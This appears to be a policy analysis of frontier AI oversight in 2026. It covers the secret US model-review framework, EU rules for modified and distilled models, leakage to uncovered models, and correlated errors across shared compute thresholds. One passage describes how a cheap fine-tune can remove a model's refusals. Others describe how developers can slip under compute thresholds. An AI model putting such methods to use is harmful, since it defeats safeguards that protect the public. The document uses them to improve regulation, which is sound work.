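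The order explicitly bars reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. On paper, a developer can therefore ignore the process, but one that takes part can't use the order to challenge the result in court.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad launch.

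The argument is convincing about the pressure on companies but less convincing about the order. The government already had the separate power to impose export controls, and the order did not expand it. But a developer that has watched a competitor lose its newest products for weeks may not feel free to refuse a request. The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

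### The dispute over the unpublished framework

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework on time. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official said that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

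Other information had become scarcer too. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had called for the framework to be published.

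The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to enforce its request for government records under the US Freedom of Information Act. The group wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the process, Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In its complaint, the group calls the process a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

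The government produced 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports an agreement in September. On 30 October, despite this agreement, the government withheld everything it had found under the narrower request.

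Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government withheld the framework partly on the claim that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

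The process may be more restrictive than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote on 6 December that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei names neither the models nor a source, so this is weak evidence. If it is true, the government has made several decisions that outsiders cannot judge right or wrong.

### What secrecy protects

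VandeHei also describes a recent case in which secrecy was useful. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause that work, and the matter stayed private for months, until the NSA publicly warned companies and told them how to upgrade their encryption. Publishing the test results immediately would have shown foreign governments what was worth stealing before anyone had begun to fix the problem.

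Publishing a hacking benchmark can be dangerous if it contains working attacks or unpatched flaws. Keeping any test secret also makes it harder to tune a model to it.

That argument is weaker than it looks in the American case, because secrecy protects the test least against the companies with the most opportunity to game it. The government may share its assessments with the developers whose models it tests, and three of those developers commented on the draft framework. A large company that submits one model after another will gradually learn what the test rewards and where the threshold is, while voters, journalists and small competitors will learn nothing.

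If the test is secret, outsiders can't check for mistakes or favouritism. A failed run like R1's would have gone unnoticed if Hobbhahn and colleagues had published only a list of designated models. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical election case in which the government secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner with early access to the latest models and turns down its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened, but with the partner lists secret, a fair government couldn't prove that it hadn't.

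Secrecy may also cause the test to miss models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that published criteria matter more in a voluntary scheme, because companies need predictability when they decide whether to take part. If a developer stays out, it is never designated, even if its model is dangerous.

### Which parts to publish

Deciding whether to keep a test secret is easier when each part is considered separately. De Mooy points to US export controls, which have for decades used public cut-offs, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. An AI rule could similarly make the cut-offs public and keep the assessment methods secret.

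| Part of the test | Who should see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The target condition and the cut-off | Everyone | Nobody can define an error without them |
| Scoring method, tools and time limits | Everyone, except details that would help an attacker | Outsiders can spot faults such as a short answer limit |
| The questions | Testers and cleared auditors until the test retires them | Developers can't tune a model to them |
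| The result for one model, with reasons | The developer at once, the public when it is safe | The developer can contest a mistake |
| Yearly totals and error rates | Everyone | The public can judge the system without seeing any one test |

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which the US standards agency started in July 2026, shows that a test can work with a public method and hidden questions. Researchers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on unseen data in a closed environment. The first three tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so AITE hasn't yet shown that the approach works for dangerous abilities.

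If testers send hidden questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record them, and the questions are no longer hidden. Testers therefore need to run the model themselves in a closed environment or replace the questions after each use. Hidden questions can also contain mistakes that outsiders would have caught. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that even a well-known public benchmark may include unanswerable questions and wrong answers. Publishing harmless questions after they are retired would let outsiders check past decisions without helping anyone tune a new model.

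De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Those figures would show how strict the system is, but not how accurate. To show accuracy, the government would also have to publish its test's error rates on dangerous and harmless control models, which it could do without revealing the test questions.

Small numbers limit what such figures can show. If the NSA designated five models in a year and a later review found one of the designations wrong, the true share of wrong designations could be anywhere from under 1 to 72 percent. Favouritism is even harder to see in the totals, so someone has to read the files. If two companies each have four dangerous models and the test misses two of the eight at random, both misses will come from the same company 43 percent of the time, so that pattern alone is weak evidence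 of favouritism.

**Auditors with security clearance.** The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

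These centres would be good at finding technical errors and resisting pressure from developers. They would be worse placed to expose political favouritism, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An inspector general or a congressional committee would be more independent of the NSA, and the centres could do the technical work for them. Auditors could also run blind re-tests on a random sample of models.

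De Mooy proposes that the government give a developer written reasons, with narrow exceptions for national security, and let it appeal to a different authority. The Atlantic Council piece also calls for a way to appeal or narrow an order, and for a published distinction between a flaw that a company can simply repair and a national-security emergency. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that drug approvals and vehicle safety reviews already combine some published criteria with records that courts or outside experts can eventually examine.

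An appeal can correct a mistaken designation but not a false negative, and a company that the government favours has no reason to appeal. An appeals system therefore also needs random re-tests.

De Mooy would also let a model go on sale automatically when the review period ended, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and stated its grounds. Automatic expiry suits a restriction on political speech, but it is risky for a model that might help attackers unless the government has a usable power to extend the review.

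A test of political persuasion has little need for American-style secrecy, because a list of policy questions would not help an attacker. But if an independent body published the exact topics months ahead, developers could tune their models to them. The body could instead publish the method, the cut-off and a long list of issues, such as 50, then draw the test topics by public lottery after every developer had submitted its model.

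## Circumvention through offshore release and derivative models

A threshold protects people only while they use the models it covers, however good its test is. They can end up using an uncovered model if a foreign company serves them directly, if someone hosts a model with public weights, or if someone modifies or distils a designated model into one that doesn't inherit the designation.

| Route | Invented example | Who has a provider's duties in the EU |
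|---|---|---|
| Foreign service | A company in Asia offers its chatbot to people in France | The company in Asia |
| Hosted open weights | A Dutch firm sells access to an American model that it downloaded | Usually the American developer |
| Derivative model | A hobbyist retrains a model so that it stops refusing requests | The hobbyist, but only if the modification is very large |

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that offers a model in the EU is the model's provider, wherever the company is based. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there. If a developer uploads a model's weights to a download site, the developer is the provider, not the site. The developer can exclude the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", but then any company that builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the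 provider.

That leaves few legal gaps for foreign services and hosted weights, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the EU, and it can do little about people who run downloaded weights at home. The American review framework is weaker against foreign developers because it is voluntary.

### Avoidance and ordinary switching

A developer that releases a model abroad to escape testing is avoiding the rule, and so is an attacker who picks a model because it has no filters. A company that switches models because another is cheaper isn't avoiding the rule, although it loses the same safeguards.

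Developers commonly switch between AI models in ordinary use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that half of the developers it surveyed used both open and closed models. The best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index, at 60 percent of the price. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, seven of them from Chinese companies. Mozilla favours open models, but the usage figures come from OpenRouter's own traffic.

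These figures don't show that rules drove anyone away, and price is a likelier explanation. DeepSeek took first place from Google in weekly OpenRouter requests on 3 August, a month after Anthropic's Fable 5 returned from its government-ordered shutdown.

A regulator can use a comparison group to estimate how much use a rule pushes to uncovered models. Suppose 40 percent of a model's use moves to uncovered models in the six months after designation, while a similar model in a country without the rule loses 15 percent. The rule then probably caused about 25 points of the 40. The full 40 percent still counts toward the remaining risk, but easing the rule would bring back at most 25 points.

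The June shutdown offers a natural experiment, because request logs from before, during and after it would show where customers went and how many came back. Anthropic knows how many returned, and OpenRouter and the large hosting companies have partial records of where customers went.

### The one-third rule

Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission uses compute as an indicator of such a change, so a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

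The modifier may not know that figure. If it can't estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it doesn't. The lower figure comes from the level at which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. For the invented models M, which is in the systemic-risk class, and N, which isn't, the rule gives these limits:

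| Original model | Its training compute | Limit if the modifier knows this | Fallback limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| N | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The fallback is three times stricter for M and 60 times stricter for N, so a modifier has good reason to find out the real figure.

The Commission chose a relative limit because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed limit would penalise people who work with large models. The Commission also reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a big modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications.

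Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit must notify the European Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties. Anyone who modifies another model beyond the limit has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently cross the limit. The Commission's FAQ presents this as a benefit, because most companies can adapt models without a heavy compliance burden.

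The rule has gaps even for large modifications. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines don't specify whether one company's successive modifications count cumulatively. If they do, four modifications of 10 percent each would cross the limit. Four companies could each add 10 percent without any of them crossing it.

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, explains that an earlier draft had a second test for systemic risk. A modifier would also have become a provider if its compute and the original model's together crossed 10^25 FLOP for the first time. If a company added 2 × 10^24 FLOP to an open model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 would cross that threshold, so the draft would have covered the company. The final rule doesn't, because the added compute is only 22 percent of the original, below the required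 one-third.

The original developer can't use the one-third rule to avoid its duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the developer's own later fine-tuning is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model.

### A small fine-tune with a large effect

Developers commonly estimate training compute as six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. If M has 500 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, that gives

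6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose M's weights are public, and someone writes 20,000 examples in which a chatbot answers requests that M normally refuses. At 500 tokens each, they come to 10 million tokens. Training M on them once takes

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP,

which is a millionth of M's original training compute and about one 333,000th of the limit. It equals roughly a day's work for a single Nvidia A100 chip at its rated speed.

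Suppose M refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests before the fine-tune and only 5 afterwards. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which minimal fine-tuning did change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. They give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. Nobody has to evaluate the result if that organisation doesn't count as a provider.

Lowering the limit wouldn't solve this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning towards the existing compute thresholds once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, whether in one round or several. That would help with repeated large modifications, but the fine-tune of M would still be 150,000 times too small to count. A limit low enough to cover it would also cover almost every company that adapts a model for its customers. *On Regulating Downstream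 AI Developers* (2025) says compute limits are easy to measure, but warns that they miss modifications that use little compute and still raise risk, and that developers could stop just below the limit.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third limit and add "consequence scanning", a short structured check for major new risks. A company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary machinery data would pass the check. One that fine-tunes it on hate speech would become a provider, however little compute it used. Checking for new risks is the right aim, but it depends on the modifier being honest. An attacker won't be, so the proposal would mainly help with careless companies.

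When a modification falls below the limit, responsibility for it is unclear. Orrick reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving responsibility with the original developer, who may not know about the modification, and recommends contracts that require customers to report changes. Developers of open weights do not negotiate contracts with the people who download them. They can put safety restrictions in the licence, which the guidelines allow if the restrictions are reasonable, but anonymous users can ignore them.

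### Comparing behaviour before and after

A regulator could instead measure how much the model changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do this.

Their preferred method gives each model a profile of four broad abilities, based on how hard a task it can handle in each. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences. In this invented example, a company modifies a model twice:

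| | Ability A | Ability B | Ability C | Ability D | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | |
| After one modification | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| After two | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

If the limit were 0.6, the model would count as new after the second modification. The researchers also considered using only the largest single difference, but that figure would stay at 0.4 and miss the accumulated change. Adding up the differences therefore handles successive modifications better than the one-third rule, as long as later changes don't reverse earlier ones.

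The other method compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions. Its measure, Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), corrects for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show anyway:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the original and modified models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64 percent of the time and they would give the same wrong answer about 1 percent of the time, for an expected agreement of 65 percent. If they agree on 90 percent of the questions, CAPA is 0.25 / 0.35, or about 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected from independent models. The full version is more informative because it uses the probability each model gives to every option, but it requires access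 to those probabilities.

The two methods can disagree. A modified model could get different questions right while keeping the same overall level, which changes CAPA but not the profile. It could also answer every easy question as before and improve sharply on the hard ones, which changes the profile more than CAPA. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because profiles capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of benchmark.

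This preference is a problem for safety. The fine-tune taught M no new facts or skills, so its ability profile would hardly move, but it changed M's propensity, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities. The researchers recognise that a model's risk can change in this way while its capabilities stay the same, but leave propensity profiles to future work. A regulator could cover this case more simply by putting the same dangerous requests to both versions and counting refusals, since a drop from 98 to 5 is clear without sophisticated statistics.

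Testing every modified model would be expensive, so the study also considers cheaper indicators, including cost, compute, the amount and variety of data, and how many parameters changed. Compute doesn't apply to all modifications. For example, quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, involves no training.

The researchers propose an experiment to find out which indicators work. A team would apply one kind of modification at several strengths to several models, measure how much each model's profile changed, and check whether the indicator predicted the change. In their example, the team would quantise three small, older language models to 8, 6 and 4 bits. Nobody had run the experiment when they wrote, and they set no limit for either method because they regard that as a policy choice.

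Both methods also need a reliable baseline. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that general-purpose AI systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. Anyone can rerun the original version of an open-weight model, but only the developer can rerun that of a closed model, and only if it kept the old version.

### Distillation

A model trained on another model's outputs may have no earlier version to compare it with. Suppose a company pays for access to M and uses it to generate 10 billion tokens of worked answers. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 10^22 FLOP. The company uses the answers in training its own model, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The combined compute is less than a third of the systemic-risk threshold, and the one-third rule doesn't apply because the company never modified M.

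A new model distilled from M can pick up M's programming skill from ordinary, permitted answers, but it doesn't get the separate filter that blocks hacking requests to M. Hacker and Holweg argue that the law should presume that a model distilled from one above the threshold has the same capabilities, unless evidence shows otherwise. That would put the burden of proof on the company with the best information. But the regulator would first have to prove the distillation, and testing the new model directly may be easier.

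In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks with the US in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

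The defence is correct that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and Pacchiardi and colleagues list it among the popular ways to alter models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, and distillation's popularity doesn't show that a company kept to those terms.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts come from interested or anonymous sources. If the US official is right, tighter checks on who buys access to American models would widen the gap considerably, but if distillation is only one factor among several, Chinese developers would keep much of their progress.

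### Three measures of escape

| Measure | How to calculate it | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Use that moves to uncovered models, divided by all affected use | Use of each model before and after the rule, with a comparison group | Developers, hosting companies, routing services such as OpenRouter |
| Share of known derivatives assessed | Derivatives that someone has tested for the relevant danger, divided by all known derivatives | A register of derivatives and their test results | Download sites, modifiers, testers, regulators |
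| Matching delay | Days from a designated model's release until an uncovered model reaches the same level | Release dates and results on the same test | Independent testers for general ability; companies and governments for most dangerous abilities |

Nobody has complete data on leakage, because people who run a model on their own computers don't report their use to anyone. Use through hosting companies is easier to count. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A few hosting companies could therefore supply much of the data, though tokens measure activity rather than the number of users.

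The share of derivatives assessed can understate or overstate how much testing covers. If testers have examined 20 of 500 known derivatives, the share is only 4 percent, but those 20 might account for 70 percent of derivative use. A regulator should publish both figures. It should also avoid rewarding a high share, because the easiest way to raise it is to stop looking for derivatives. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which would provide a count of the derivatives that developers register.

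### How 80 percent becomes 52 percent

Suppose safeguards on a designated model remove 80 percent of the risk for users who stay with it. Because of the rule, 40 percent of use moves to an uncovered model that has no safeguards and carries 90 percent of the original risk. If the total risk was 100 before the rule, the amount left is

60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.9 = 12 + 36 = 48.

The total falls by 52 percent, not 80, and three-quarters of what remains comes from the users who left. All the numbers are invented. In general, if L is the share that moves, s the share of risk that safeguards remove and r the uncovered model's risk relative to the original, the remaining share is

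(1 − L)(1 − s) + L × r.

Stricter safeguards can do less good overall than looser ones if they frustrate more users into switching to an uncovered model. In the next table, the uncovered model still has 90 percent of the original risk.

| Safeguards | Risk removed for those who stay | Use that moves | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 10% | 55% |
| Medium | 80% | 40% | 52% |
| Strict | 95% | 60% | 44% |

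The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 before the model returned flags harmless programming requests more often, and each mistaken refusal gives an ordinary customer a reason to try a competitor.

The formula assumes that the people who leave are as risky as those who stay. For weapons and hacking they are probably riskier, because someone planning an attack has more reason to avoid a filter than an ordinary user does. If the 40 percent who leave account for 70 percent of the original risk, the remaining risk is 30 × 0.2 + 70 × 0.9 = 69 percent of the original, a reduction of only 31 percent.

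A model that the rules don't cover may also have some protection. Moonshot, for example, removed cyberattack material from the training data of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The reduced score was still well above the previous version's 33 percent.

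### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
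|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

By 3 December 2026, the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, had grown from 64 to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better one. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

These figures are measured back from the open model, but a regulator wants to know how long after a designated model's release an open model will match it. Raschka's data allow a rough calculation for Fable 5. Anthropic released it on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher, became available for download on 4 November. An open model therefore took at most 148 days to match Fable 5 in general ability.

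Other measures give similar results. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and calculates a gap of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of test. On one index, the trend in June pointed to a gap of zero by 3 December, while the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a different index from the same firm, so the trend had clearly overestimated how quickly open models would catch up.

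Cloutier and colleagues argue against measuring all past models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. A saturated test will show no gap, even if the closed models are far ahead on newer tasks. In the other direction, Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores in private well before release.

A delay of two to six months helps defend against hacking because defenders can use it to find and repair flaws. It offers no protection against political persuasion, where targeted training has already made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a commercial one. General indexes can't show the delay for a specific dangerous ability. That would require running the same hacking or biology test on the earlier and later models, and the organisations that run such tests publish few results.

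### Controls on exports, hosting and downloads

Governments can try to block each route. The June directive against Anthropic applied export controls to a hosted model and took effect within hours. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the government's reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because Anthropic also agreed to additional safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

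The leakage formula supports a weaker version of the argument. Suppose a government withdraws a model completely, 60 percent of its use moves to an uncovered model with 90 percent of the risk, and the rest stops. The remaining risk is 54 percent of the original, compared with 48 percent when the model stayed available with medium safeguards. Withdrawal works best when no comparable model exists, but current evidence suggests that other models match a leading model within a few months.

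Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, considers that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are an obvious one, because the strongest open models need expensive hardware. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip, 23 points below. A government could require large hosts to put filters on models above a capability threshold. Anyone who needed the strongest model would then have to accept the filter, buy a lot of hardware or find a host abroad. People content with a weaker model could still run it themselves.

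Download sites are a poorer place to intervene after release, because existing copies stay in circulation. The sites could still ask uploaders to name the parent model, which would make derivatives easier to count.

The effect of any control also depends on what other governments do. Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Chinese developers have released many open models, but China's policy is less settled than this suggests. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. If China did restrict its developers, that would probably affect the supply of open models more than any Western rule.

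In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether American law treats model weights as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. American courts have generally required systems that license speech to have clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. The current American framework would meet those requirements poorly because its test is secret and the order provides no appeal. This objection is strongest near an election, when the government has a stake in the decision.

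Public weights let researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, retrain it and examine how it works. Without public weights, outsiders would find it much harder to make the behavioural comparisons that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. Mozilla gives examples of other benefits, such as speech models for te reo Māori that a New Zealand broadcaster builds itself, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone without a signal. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) also asks what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, since a country without its own leading AI company may rely on weights it can run on its own servers.

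These are good arguments against a general ban, but they are weaker against a rule limited to the most capable models, which wouldn't apply to a cassava app. Such a rule could require developers to test a model for specified dangers before they publish its weights, with public criteria, a fixed deadline and a right to go to court. The test should include a fine-tune that takes little computing, like the one applied to M, because refusals that someone can remove with a day's computing offer little protection once the weights are public.

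## When every rule relies on the same threshold

One reason for governments to copy each other's thresholds is that developers then gain little by releasing a model abroad. But governments that copy a threshold also copy its mistakes, so a model that one rule wrongly lets through will also get through every other rule that uses the same test.

### Shared tests and shared algorithms

The term "threshold monoculture" adapts "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm or AI model. A typical example is employers who all screen job applicants with one program. In threshold monoculture, decision-makers share a test and use it to make decisions about AI models.

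Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed the employers' problem in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021). In their mathematical model, two employers hire in turn from the same pool, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant who is still available. If both use the same algorithm, the second employer gets the second name on the same flawed list, but if it ranks the applicants itself, it usually gets its own first choice. They proved that the two employers can make worse hires overall with the shared algorithm, even when it is more accurate than either employer's own judgment.

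That proof depends on employers competing for workers, because hiring someone takes that person off the market. California and the EU can both regulate the same model, so the proof doesn't show that regulators should prefer several weaker tests to one stronger test.

Rules that rely on the same threshold make correlated errors, as hiring systems can. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues looked at people whom every system fails, such as an applicant whom every employer rejects. They measured the ratio of such people to the number expected if the systems failed independently. A regulator can calculate the same ratio for dangerous models that every test misses. Unlike an applicant, who doesn't want to be rejected everywhere, a developer may well want its model to pass every test, which gives it a reason to look for a flaw the tests share.

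### How two compute figures spread

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As far as outsiders could tell, no model had yet reached that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remained in use.

| Rule | Year | Compute figure (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
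| US Executive Order 14110 | 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 10^25 | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | 2024 | 10^26 | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 | 2025 | 10^26 | In force |
| South Korea's decree under its AI Basic Act | 2026 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 2026 | 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Legislatures that copy an existing threshold avoid a technical argument, and developers get one figure to plan around. The copying may continue, since Ziosi (2026) expects in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

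The two thresholds differ a little in which models they cover, since a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is in the EU's class and outside the American ones. But both are based on training compute, and the invented model N, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, is not covered by any rule in the table.

More efficient training has weakened all of these rules at once. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that McCandlish said only "most", so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. McCandlish also said that an incident involving Hugging Face fell outside regulation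 because the rules relied on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone.

The other cause is reasoning at run time, because existing compute rules impose no duties based on it. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best score on its capabilities index to April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reasoning drove the gains, but if it did, every legislature's compute rules missed them at the same time.

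Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about 100 times below the compute of leading models. He also argues that the cost of compliance would give rich laboratories an edge over smaller ones. McCandlish's disclosure weakens the first point, because a frontier model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The concern about smaller developers is stronger, though a revenue floor would address most of it. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

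Lowering the compute threshold would help only temporarily. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a hypothetical two-thirds a year, efficiency gains would cancel a tenfold cut in the threshold in about two years.

### Three tests with a common flaw

How much adding tests helps depends on whether the tests make errors on the same models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three tests each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones, and that a flag from any of them leads to designation. If their errors are independent, a dangerous model escapes designation 0.2³ = 0.8 percent of the time, because all three tests must miss it.

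Now suppose the three tests share a flaw, such as a length limit that is too short for reasoning models, and it defeats all of them for 15 percent of dangerous models. Each test still misses 20 percent in total, so it misses (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 5.9 percent, of the models that the flaw doesn't affect. The share that escapes all three tests is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 15 percent.

This is almost 19 times the figure for independent tests, yet nobody who examined the tests one at a time would notice a difference.

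The regulator could also require two flags out of three:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed, independent tests | Dangerous models missed, shared flaw | Harmless models designated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Any of three | 0.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 15.8% | 0.7% |

The last column assumes that false alarms are independent across the three tests, so the rate under the any-test rule is 1 − 0.95³. If the tests always flagged the same harmless models, every rule would designate 5 percent of all harmless models.

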